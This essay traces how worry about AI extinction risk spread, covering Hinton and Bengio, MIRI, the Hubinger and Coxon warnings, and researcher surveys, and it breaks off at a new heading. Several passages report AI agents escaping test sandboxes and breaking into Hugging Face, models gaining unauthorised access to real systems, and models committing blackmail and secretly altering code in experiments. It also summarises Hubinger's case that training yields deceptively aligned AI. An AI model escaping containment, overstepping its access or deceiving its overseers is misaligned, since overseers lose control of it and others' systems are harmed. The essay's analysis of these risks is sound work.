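In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. It was trained only to predict the next word of a text, yet it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after seeing a few examples. Most of the improvement came from making the same kind of network larger, which challenged the view that human-level AI would require undiscovered ideas. But GPT-3 also wrote a lot of nonsense, and few people outside the field tried it.

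OpenAI's staff were already quarrelling over how fast to go. Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Dario Amodei led a safety faction against a business faction around OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and usually lost. Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Paul Christiano left the same year to start a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center.

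In early 2022 OpenAI reported applying the method behind the simulated backflip to language models. People compared written answers instead of video clips, and they preferred those of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, used the same approach. A method that safety researchers had developed to make machines do what people want had turned a research model into a popular product, and competitors hurried to build their own.

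### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as computer science's Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio both said publicly that they had come to fear the technology they had helped to build.

Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023 to speak freely. According to MIT Sloan, he had long thought that computer models were weaker than the brain. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that he "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and that "they're very close to it now". In March 2023, when CBS asked him whether AI could wipe out humanity, he answered, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say" (Smithsonian Magazine, *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*).

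One of his reasons was that digital machines can share what they learn. Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, passes on the argument from a talk that Hinton gave in Cambridge. Human speech carries about 39 bits of information per second. Suppose that each of GPT-3's numbers takes 16 bits. Someone who tried to pass on everything the model had learned by talking would need

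$$\frac{175\times 10^{9}\times 16}{39}\approx 7\times 10^{10}\ \text{seconds}$$

or roughly 2,300 years. A fast link between two computers, carrying 100 billion bits per second, needs 28 seconds. If a machine ever learns as well as a person does, a thousand copies could therefore study different things and pool the results, which a thousand people can't do. The argument doesn't show that machines will learn that well.

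Bengio's account is more useful for explaining the change because he describes what he believed before. He read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019, understood the argument, and sided with Russell on several points in the debate with LeCun. But he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and would probably work quite differently from existing systems, so nobody could yet design safeguards for it. Ng had said much the same in 2015. Bengio was glad that some people studied safety, but he continued his own research.

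When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by the system than reassured by its mistakes. He had argued in his papers that reasoning would require new ingredients. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was clearly better at reasoning, yet as far as he could tell, OpenAI had mainly used more computing power and more or better data. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He had already accepted the argument about badly chosen goals, but ChatGPT changed his view of how soon it would matter.

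Bengio told TIME that his reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral", and that it is very hard to learn that work one thought was good may be catastrophic. In his essay, he suggests that researchers reach for reassuring arguments because they want to think well of themselves. This motive may explain some scepticism, but it can't show who is right, and Bengio says his own thinking is probably biased too.

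### A sentence that sceptics could not sign

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Musk signed it, but no laboratory agreed to the pause.

The one-sentence statement that followed in May 2023 called for making the prevention of human extinction by AI a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed first, followed by Altman and the heads of other leading laboratories, according to the newsletter Obsolete. People worried about extinction had left that worry out of the 2015 letter on robust AI, so someone who thought superintelligence impossible could sign it. That person could hardly have signed the 2023 statement, which was entirely about extinction.

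Governments responded by setting up safety institutes, whose own technical staff test AI models. Britain announced one around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and the United States soon did the same. Christiano joined the American institute in 2024. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in 2026. But it can test only the models it has access to, and Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Anthropic had not given its latest model to testers outside the United States.

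### MIRI goes to the public

MIRI's founders had planned to build a superhuman AI before anyone else did, but by 2020 its leaders had lost faith in their research. ChatGPT later gave them an audience for warnings about AI, and in 2023 MIRI shifted much of its effort to explaining the dangers of AI to the public and to politicians. The next year it enlarged its communications team and started a programme on technical governance. It now says that it tried and failed to prevent the emergency, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until somebody solves the alignment problem.

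Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published in September 2025. Part of their argument is that engineers train neural networks and don't write their goals, so nobody can be sure what goals a network will have once it is more capable than people. Kaste (2025), who interviewed Soares for NPR, reported that critics like Soares think the technology behind ChatGPT has made alignment harder. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected programmers to design an AI's goal system themselves.

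Many others in the community had deliberately avoided publicity. As Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* explains, they feared that telling the world how powerful AI might become would start a race to build it, so they preferred to talk privately to researchers and officials. Their fear had some basis, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But avoiding publicity left them with few supporters among ordinary voters. A protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most.

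A larger audience also brought a new risk of violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. A blog account in his name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Chris Lehane, an executive at OpenAI, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". PauseAI, a protest group whose online chat the suspect had reportedly used, condemned the attack. One suspect is very weak evidence about the readers of a bestseller. Still, a person who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may think violence is justified, and the book's supporters have to take that risk seriously.

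The campaign reached some lawmakers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the book persuaded Representative Greg Casar. He also quotes Soares's account of a meeting in Washington in autumn 2026. Soares, who used to struggle to get such meetings, said it was planned with one representative, but about six members of Congress came in to ask how much time was left.

Other early researchers went to the companies. Of the four technical advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016, Amodei and Christopher Olah co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano joined a board at OpenAI in September 2026. Anthropic also hired Jan Leike, formerly of FHI, and Evan Hubinger, formerly of MIRI. Allan Dafoe moved from Oxford to Google DeepMind. Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. MIRI now wants governments to stop the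 work that many of its former colleagues and advisers do.

### The summer of 2026

Until 2026, the best evidence that AI systems might act against people came from experiments. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* recounts how Anthropic's researchers watched models commit blackmail and secretly change code in simulated situations. A sceptic could answer that the researchers had designed those situations to test whether the models would misbehave.

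In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It meant to keep them in "sandboxes", computers cut off from the outside world, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems three times, after mistakes in test set-up.

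The attack affected even people who had known the arguments for years. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum, who already distrusted the AI companies, wrote in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* that they were amazed at how little OpenAI had known about what its agents were doing.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives said so more openly in private than to the press. He had also worked at OpenAI and thought neither company was behaving responsibly. In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but had joined the race because they trusted nobody else to win it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled such a race at FHI years before.

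Several senior people publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads oversight research at Anthropic, wrote that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. Christiano had long expected AI to improve gradually enough for people to make it safe, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control "in the very near term".

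On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for its rivals. Altman said OpenAI would match it, and Musk posted "Dario is right". In November Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, joined in. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports his warning that people might lose control of self-improving machines. LeCun had been Meta's chief AI scientist until about a year earlier.

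### Hubinger's two warnings

Evan Hubinger, the first-named author of the 2019 paper on deceptive alignment, gave much the same warning before and after all this. La Nación's *Durante años advirtieron que la IA podría matar a todos los humanos* (2026), a translation of a Washington Post report, describes a talk he gave in summer 2022 to a group in Berkeley who had come to learn about AI risk. He told them he guessed that a deceptive AI would kill people if they put it in a position where it thought it could. He had finished university three years earlier and worked for MIRI, a non-profit that few people had heard of. He had also been at MIRI when he discussed his research on the AI Alignment Podcast.

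*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an edited transcript posted by evhub (2022), borrows a comparison from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a large business and has to choose somebody to run it. Some candidates want to help, some only want to please the child, and others plan to take over the business. The child can't pick out the schemers by watching, because they are trying to look helpful.

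Hubinger argued that engineers training a neural network have the same problem. To predict whether they will get an honest network or a scheming one, they need to know which kind is easier to reach through training. Training might always arrive at the simplest network that does the job, or the result might depend on accidents along the way. Hubinger found evidence for both possibilities and leaned slightly towards the first. He admitted that researchers understood little about this, but still argued in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that deception was the default outcome.

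| | Summer 2022 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's job | Researcher at MIRI | Head of alignment science at Anthropic |
| Audience | Trainees in Berkeley, then readers of LessWrong | Anyone on X |
| Claim | Training produces deceptive AI by default | More than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years |
| AI in the news | Language models, months before ChatGPT | Agents that had broken into real companies |
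| Response | 105 points and 28 comments, nine of them his own | Tens of millions of views and replies from lawmakers |

Some AI safety researchers paid attention to Hubinger's 2022 talk, but it went unnoticed elsewhere. He had already given versions of it at Anthropic and at Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and Christiano commented on the transcript.

His second warning, a reply to Coxon, was if anything more cautious. He added that the risk from existing models was low, and Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* points out that the 10% was his personal estimate, not Anthropic's. But he wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Nobody at MIRI could have told the public that in 2022. It is easy to dismiss an outsider's argument about what training might produce, but as the company's own head of alignment, he knew directly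 whether it had a plan.

### What made the difference?

Hubinger's employer, his audience and the state of AI all changed between the two warnings, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these changes. Two other cases help a little. Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), even though he was young and unknown, so a famous name wasn't necessary. But a resignation wasn't enough by itself. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. His departure made the news, but the reaction was much smaller than the reaction to Coxon's. By the time Coxon resigned, people had spent weeks reading about agents that broke into other companies' systems.

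Improvements in AI explain the change better than any other factor, because the dates fit. ChatGPT came out months before Hinton and Bengio spoke up, and Bengio says it changed his mind. Later converts tell similar stories. Nathan Lambert, formerly of the Allen Institute for AI, hadn't taken seriously Amodei's prediction that AI would take over software engineering. By 2026 Lambert had stopped writing code because AI wrote it for him. In the La Nación article, he said that the safety advocates had shown remarkable foresight, but that being right about the technology so far didn't make their more speculative predictions true.

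Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, used to think researchers should put AI's immediate harms first. He lost confidence in that view after models got better at reasoning and, in late 2025, agents began to work. He now thinks rogue agents could cause havoc within a year or two, though he still finds extinction too big a leap.

Misbehaviour by AI systems influenced people like Lazar, but it came too late to explain the change in attitudes in 2023. ChatGPT had already persuaded people that machines might soon be clever enough to be dangerous. The later Hugging Face attack raised a different concern, because it showed that engineers at a leading company could lose track of what their machines were doing.

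In an article in The Spectator, Soares recalled that people thought it "weird" to talk about AI safety ten or fifteen years earlier. Famous converts such as Hinton and Bengio made the subject respectable. A politician could dismiss Yudkowsky as an amateur, but not Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Their influence better explains how the worry spread than how it started, because they needed a reason to change their own minds first.

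Funding changed attitudes more slowly. Over a decade, technology donors gave hundreds of millions of dollars for academic posts, non-profits and fellowships. Their donations paid to train people whom companies and governments could hire once they wanted safety staff. The organisation that trained Hubinger's 2022 audience received more than $15 million in 2025 from the largest safety funder. The donations can't explain Hinton's or Bengio's opinions, since both had made their careers long before this money existed. Some safety organisations have also supported social-media influencers and lobbied Congress. David Sacks, until recently the White House's adviser on AI, calls the whole network "the Doomer Industrial Complex".

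### Did the companies invent the danger?

When Hubinger's post appeared, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Many people read the post as "fear marketing", since saying a product could kill everyone also implies that it is powerful. The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk* reports that the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, was shocked by the warnings but suspected that marketing pressure might partly explain them. Other critics think the companies want to distract people from present harms, or want rules so expensive that only large firms can follow them.

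Alexander replies that the warnings are older than the companies. Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI existed and when Amodei wasn't working in the technology industry. The transcript is 62 pages long. In a 2017 interview, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei worried that competing laboratories would neglect safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. According to The New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win, so at least in that meeting, concern about AI risk was getting in the way of business.

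Older evidence also suggests that concern about AI risk is not marketing. Wiener wrote about the danger in 1960, and the Singularity Institute's staff worried about extinction when they had almost no money and nothing to sell. Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies worry as much as those inside. He overstates this by writing that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, since Hinton worked at Google until he resigned. But Hinton resigned to criticise the industry, which suggests that he was not trying to promote it.

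In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball makes a subtler version of the charge, calling extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. But his article mentions Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the year before OpenAI started, so the industry can't have invented the story. He is more convincing when he complains that journalists assume the people who build a technology must understand its future best, and so rarely question Coxon and Hubinger. A researcher can know a great deal about training language models without knowing how likely humanity is to die out. By 2026 some critics were dismissing people worried about AI because they built it, whereas critics in 2014 had dismissed such people for having no part in its development.

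The record from before 2015 shows that companies didn't make up the danger to sell products, though they may be using it to their advantage now. Amodei may have believed every word since 2013 and still prefer rules that suit Anthropic. Mowshowitz argues that companies which wanted this publicity wouldn't discourage their staff from discussing extinction, yet Hubinger and Marks both spoke publicly while working at Anthropic. A better test of a company's motives is whether it accepts limits that put it at a disadvantage. Letting outside evaluators into its offices is a small step of that kind, while withholding a model from Britain's testers suggests it is unwilling to accept such limits.

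### Who was not persuaded?

LeCun hasn't changed his mind. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that he isn't worried "at all" about extinction and regards the recent incidents as "totally preventable". He blames the Hugging Face attack on sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He also calls effective altruism "super toxic" and Amodei "deluded". He considers the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", disagreeing with critics who see them as clever advertising. LeCun has a business interest of his own, since he runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion.

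LeCun worries more that a few companies will control AI. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, reports that he fears dominant firms will shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that at a press event in Seoul on 12 October he also opposed slowing AI development. He said that outside mathematics and programming, AI mostly reproduces what people already know. He thinks AI will improve gradually in many fields, so no machine will suddenly acquire superhuman powers. He also thinks that with proper standards, AI will be safer to develop than jet aircraft.

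These are largely the arguments LeCun made in 2019, when he told Russell that nobody would be stupid enough to build a powerful machine without safeguards. OpenAI did have safeguards, and they failed. LeCun can fairly reply that better engineers would have built better ones. He also said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He meant this to be reassuring, but Wiener's bottle machine also did exactly what its owner asked.

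Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley who now works in Paris, is just as dismissive. In the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term". As Jordan tells it, Hinton believes we know how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon, and will get superintelligence by combining what many copies learn. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. He thinks OpenAI let its agents act freely in badly designed experiments, and says chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get. He calls the companies' requests for regulation "theater", and expects them to tell shareholders that they missed their targets because they were saving humanity.

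Jordan also said that people who resign in protest already have their stock options, although NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares vested. Jordan was kinder to Bengio, saying that he takes action on safety.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the claims made for deep learning, takes AI's dangers more seriously. He told Business Insider that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but he saw no credible way for it to wipe out humanity soon. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports his comments alongside a talk Christiano gave in Toronto in November, where he told listeners that most of them would probably die in an accident caused by AI.

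Sara Hooker, a former Google DeepMind researcher who now runs an AI start-up, asked where Hubinger's 10% risk estimate came from. He had published no calculation for it. Axios explains that people inside AI labs can use such a number as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but that passengers would refuse to board a plane if its maker told them the risk was one in ten. Hooker is right that the figure is imprecise, but that is no reason to think the true risk is close to zero.

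## How far did AI researchers' opinions move, according to surveys?

Since 2012, several teams have surveyed large groups of AI researchers about superhuman AI. Most of the researchers they contacted didn't respond, but no other evidence covers the whole field. Reporters mostly quote researchers who are famous or have strong views, so Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are a poor guide to what an ordinary AI researcher thinks.

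### Two early polls

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the earliest surveys in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people, and 170 (31%) replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and the median respondent gave it an even chance of existing by 2040. They then asked respondents to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe.

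On average, respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 18%, but the answers varied widely between groups. The largest group, 72 people at two conferences on AGI in Oxford, averaged 24%. Müller and Bostrom also wrote to the 100 most cited AI authors, and the 29 who replied averaged 8%. They then sent personal emails to 17 of those who hadn't replied to check whether their views differed, but got only two complete answers, too few to tell.

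In 2016 Etzioni sent a poll to 193 AAAI fellows, distinguished researchers chosen by the society, and 80 (41%) answered. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. His respondents were more eminent than those in any later survey, and a larger share replied, but he asked them only about dates.

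### The same question, with the danger included

Another survey that year asked about both. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They received 352 replies (21%) and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching that point by 2061, which fits Etzioni's result because 2061 was more than 25 years away.

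Grace and colleagues also asked about the five long-run effects, this time giving human extinction as an example of an extremely bad one. The researchers, who thought the machines were decades away, still gave that outcome a median probability of 5%.

The survey included an extract from Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Only 11% of respondents thought it didn't describe a real problem, another 19% thought the problem was unimportant, and the remaining 70% called it at least moderately important. But 63% thought working on it was less valuable at the time than working on other problems in AI, and about 8% thought it was more valuable. Half of the respondents also thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be broadly correct, while 29% thought it was likely to be.

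### What moved and when

Four later surveys repeated some of these questions. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to 3,030 authors from the same two conferences and got 524 replies (17%). *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that they asked "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?", with five possible answers from "much less" to "much more".

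AI Impacts ran the other three. In 2022 it got 738 replies, again 17%, from authors at the two conferences. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals and heard from 2,778, or 15%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all the questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. In December 2024, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, about 10%. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. It published the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

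From 2022, AI Impacts also asked more directly about the worst case. The general version of the question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Year of survey | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment | Share giving at least 10% | Share wanting more safety research | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence |
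|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | – | – | 47% | 2061 |
| 2019 | – | – | – | 68% | – |
| 2022 | 5% | 5% | 48% | 69% | 2059 or 2060 |
| 2023 | 5% | 5% | 38–51% | 70% | 2047 |
| 2024 | – | 10% | 51% | 72% | 2042 |

A dash marks a figure that is missing or not comparable. The shares giving at least 10% should be compared cautiously because the 2022 figure comes from the "extremely bad" question, the 2024 figure from the extinction question, and the 2023 range from both. For 2022, Portfolio gives 2059 as the date for machine intelligence, while *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, implies 2060. The dates are when the combined forecast of all respondents reaches 50%, not a typical respondent's answer.

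The expected date moved 19 years earlier in all, with most of the change coming between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The share of researchers who wanted more safety research also rose by 25 percentage points, but 21 of those points came between 2016 and 2019, before GPT-3, so something other than chatbots must have caused that increase. The Puerto Rico grants and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* may be part of the explanation, because they had given machine-learning researchers safety work that looked familiar, but the surveys didn't collect respondents' reasons.

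Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, even though they came to expect high-level machine intelligence much sooner. These answers can be consistent, because respondents were told to assume that such machines will exist at some point. An earlier date should change their estimate only if they think humanity needs the extra time to prepare.

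The median answer to the extinction question doubled from 5% to 10% in 2024, but opinions moved less than that suggests. People tend to give round numbers, so if 49 in 100 respondents answer 10% or more and nearly everyone else answers 5% or less, the median is 5%. If two of them then change their answer from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%. Such a change barely affects the average, which rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the earlier average.) The average is much higher than the median in both years because a minority of respondents give very large probabilities.

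So the risk estimates moved less than the other two measures, and the field in 2016 was less hostile to AI safety work than the best-known critics made it seem. Most researchers thought the danger was a problem for other people or for later, not an imaginary one. Their view was closer to Ng's than to LeCun's, and Alexander's claim that the two camps disagreed mainly about when to start seems roughly right for the ordinary researcher.

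We can't extend this conclusion back to 2009, when the AAAI panel met, because nobody had run a comparable survey by then. By 2016 researchers had already seen *Superintelligence* on the bestseller lists and an open letter signed by leaders of their own field. More "safety" is also easy to support. Zhang and colleagues described it as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so someone who worried only about self-driving cars could choose "much more". Respondents were also comparing with the present, and the number of safety researchers grew several times over between 2016 and 2024, so someone who answered "more" in both years wanted a much larger field the second time.

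### Do worried people answer more often?

Nine out of ten people invited in 2024 did not take part. If people who fear AI are more willing to complete a 15-minute survey about it, the results will exaggerate how worried the field is. The response rate also halved between 2016 and 2024, so part of the rise in 2024 could come from less interested people no longer answering.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains how the project tried to prevent this and tested for what remained. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents got about $50 each. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit when they saw the word "extinction". In 2022 Grace had tried invitations with different logos, including those of MIRI and FHI, and none made a clear difference to the number of replies. This was not a careful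 experiment, because she was mainly trying to get more replies and changed other details at the same time.

In 2023 AI Impacts also looked up people who had not replied to its survey. Women were about a third less likely to take part than the average invitee, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Only about a tenth of the people invited were women, which limits how much this could change the overall results. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also replied less often. Those who did reply expected machine intelligence sooner and gave higher chances of extinction or disempowerment, so more replies from this group would have made the results more alarming.

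The most convincing test of whether worried researchers skewed the survey is to look at respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked everyone how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people, and only 10.3% said it had been a particular interest. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who had thought so little about these machines are unlikely to have joined the survey to warn others about them.

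Some researchers do stay away because of their opinions. Tom Dietterich, the former AAAI president, declined the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took the viewpoint of people who fear existential risk, and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll which suggested that such objections might explain about 10% of refusals. She thinks this would make little difference, and a rough calculation supports her. Suppose that 85% of those invited don't reply, that a tenth of these object to the survey, and that all the objectors would have answered zero. They are then 8.5% of everyone invited. If the other non-respondents are like the people who replied, the true median is at this point in the actual answers:

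$$\frac{50-8.5}{100-8.5}\approx 45\%$$

In other words, we need the answer 45% of the way up the list instead of halfway. In 2023 that answer was still 5%.

People who did select themselves for their interest in AI risk give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that an audience at Harvard University gave an average answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the extinction question before the event, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023.

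None of these checks directly measures the views of the majority who didn't reply. In 2024, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the extinction question gave a probability of at least 10%. That is about 760 people, or 4% of the addresses AI Impacts wrote to. The real share of researchers who would give such an answer must be at least 4% and is probably much larger, but calling it "half of AI researchers" assumes that those who replied resemble those who didn't.

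The people invited also changed over time. AI Impacts expanded its list from two venues to six in 2023, but the risk answers stayed about the same. Many authors at the 2023 conferences had not been publishing in 2015, so some of the change in the table may come from newcomers rather than from researchers changing their minds. According to Portfolio, Grace and colleagues think the 2024 survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at conferences. Nobody knows whether those employees' answers would raise or lower the total.

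*Thousands of AI Authors* found that most groups responded at similar rates, which rules out some large distortions. But the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that even with a perfect response rate, researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential may be overrepresented, which could make the expected dates too early.

### Answers that change with the wording

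AI Impacts tests its wording by giving similar questions to randomly chosen parts of the sample. Some of the results differ so much that quoting an exact year is hard to justify. In the 2024 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The forecast for when all occupations would be fully automatable didn't reach 50% until 2098, 56 years later, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

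The gap was 69 years in 2023, and Grace and colleagues still could not explain it. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*, they wrote that if both questions refer to the same event, the difference "would seem to be a framing effect". The forecasts for occupations also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. So the surveys are much better evidence of a change in researchers' expectations than of when the machines will arrive.

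Wording affects the risk estimates too. Besides the general extinction question, AI Impacts asked other respondents for the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same disaster. Losing control is only one way in which AI might do so, which means that

$$P(\text{disaster through loss of control}) \;\le\; P(\text{disaster through AI})$$

In both 2022 and 2023, however, the median answer was 10% to the narrower question and 5% to the general one. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so there is no reason to think one group was more fearful. Mentioning a way the disaster could happen probably made it easier to imagine.

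A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much bigger effect. They gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who saw the usual question. Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that many people gave answers well above 10%, which can hardly all be mistaken attempts at a tiny number. She is right that rounding can't explain the median, but the experiment still suggests that some people have no settled probability in mind and are influenced by how the question is worded.

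The test on people who had thought little about the subject shows that activists did not produce the 5% figure, but it also means that many of the people who did were guessing. Respondents who had thought a lot about it gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more, and the surveys can't show which.

It is also unclear which outcomes respondents have in mind. "Permanent and severe disempowerment" could mean machines that take over, or a dictator who uses AI to stay in power forever. Grace thinks extinction may account for only a small part of the risk respondents report, because some described other disasters in their comments. When the 2024 survey asked about particular problems over the next thirty years, 83% of respondents saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier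 to spread false information, such as faked videos, compared with 46% for a very powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

A separate survey of more than 4,000 researchers included an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. Its response rate was 4%, even lower than that of the AI Impacts survey. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about faked videos.

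Researchers can rate the risk as high without wanting AI progress to slow down. In 2024, 34% of respondents said faster progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful about the future, 34% preferred slower progress, and 29% preferred the existing pace. The share who wanted much slower progress had risen from 5% to 9%.

### Polls since the attack on Hugging Face

AI Impacts collected the answers to its latest survey nineteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Alexander expects researchers would sound more worried if asked the same questions now. This is plausible, but nobody has published a repeat of the survey.

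The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, a share no higher than in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted to pause it. Together they exceed the 34% who preferred slower progress in 2024, but Cybernews asked specifically about the most powerful models, and its sample was very small. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* adds that 22.3% of the respondents thought AGI already existed, so they were hardly discussing the same technology as the researchers surveyed in 2016.

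The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, also arrived at 10%, drawing on more than 270 experts. But according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, this was the chance of more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses within five years, without further safeguards. A computer virus could meet that definition through financial losses alone, without killing anybody.

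## Which early arguments and objections have held up?

Engineers have since built some of the machines the two sides argued about, so people can now check several of the early claims against what those machines do, rather than rely on surveys, which can't settle who was right.

### Resources and shutdown

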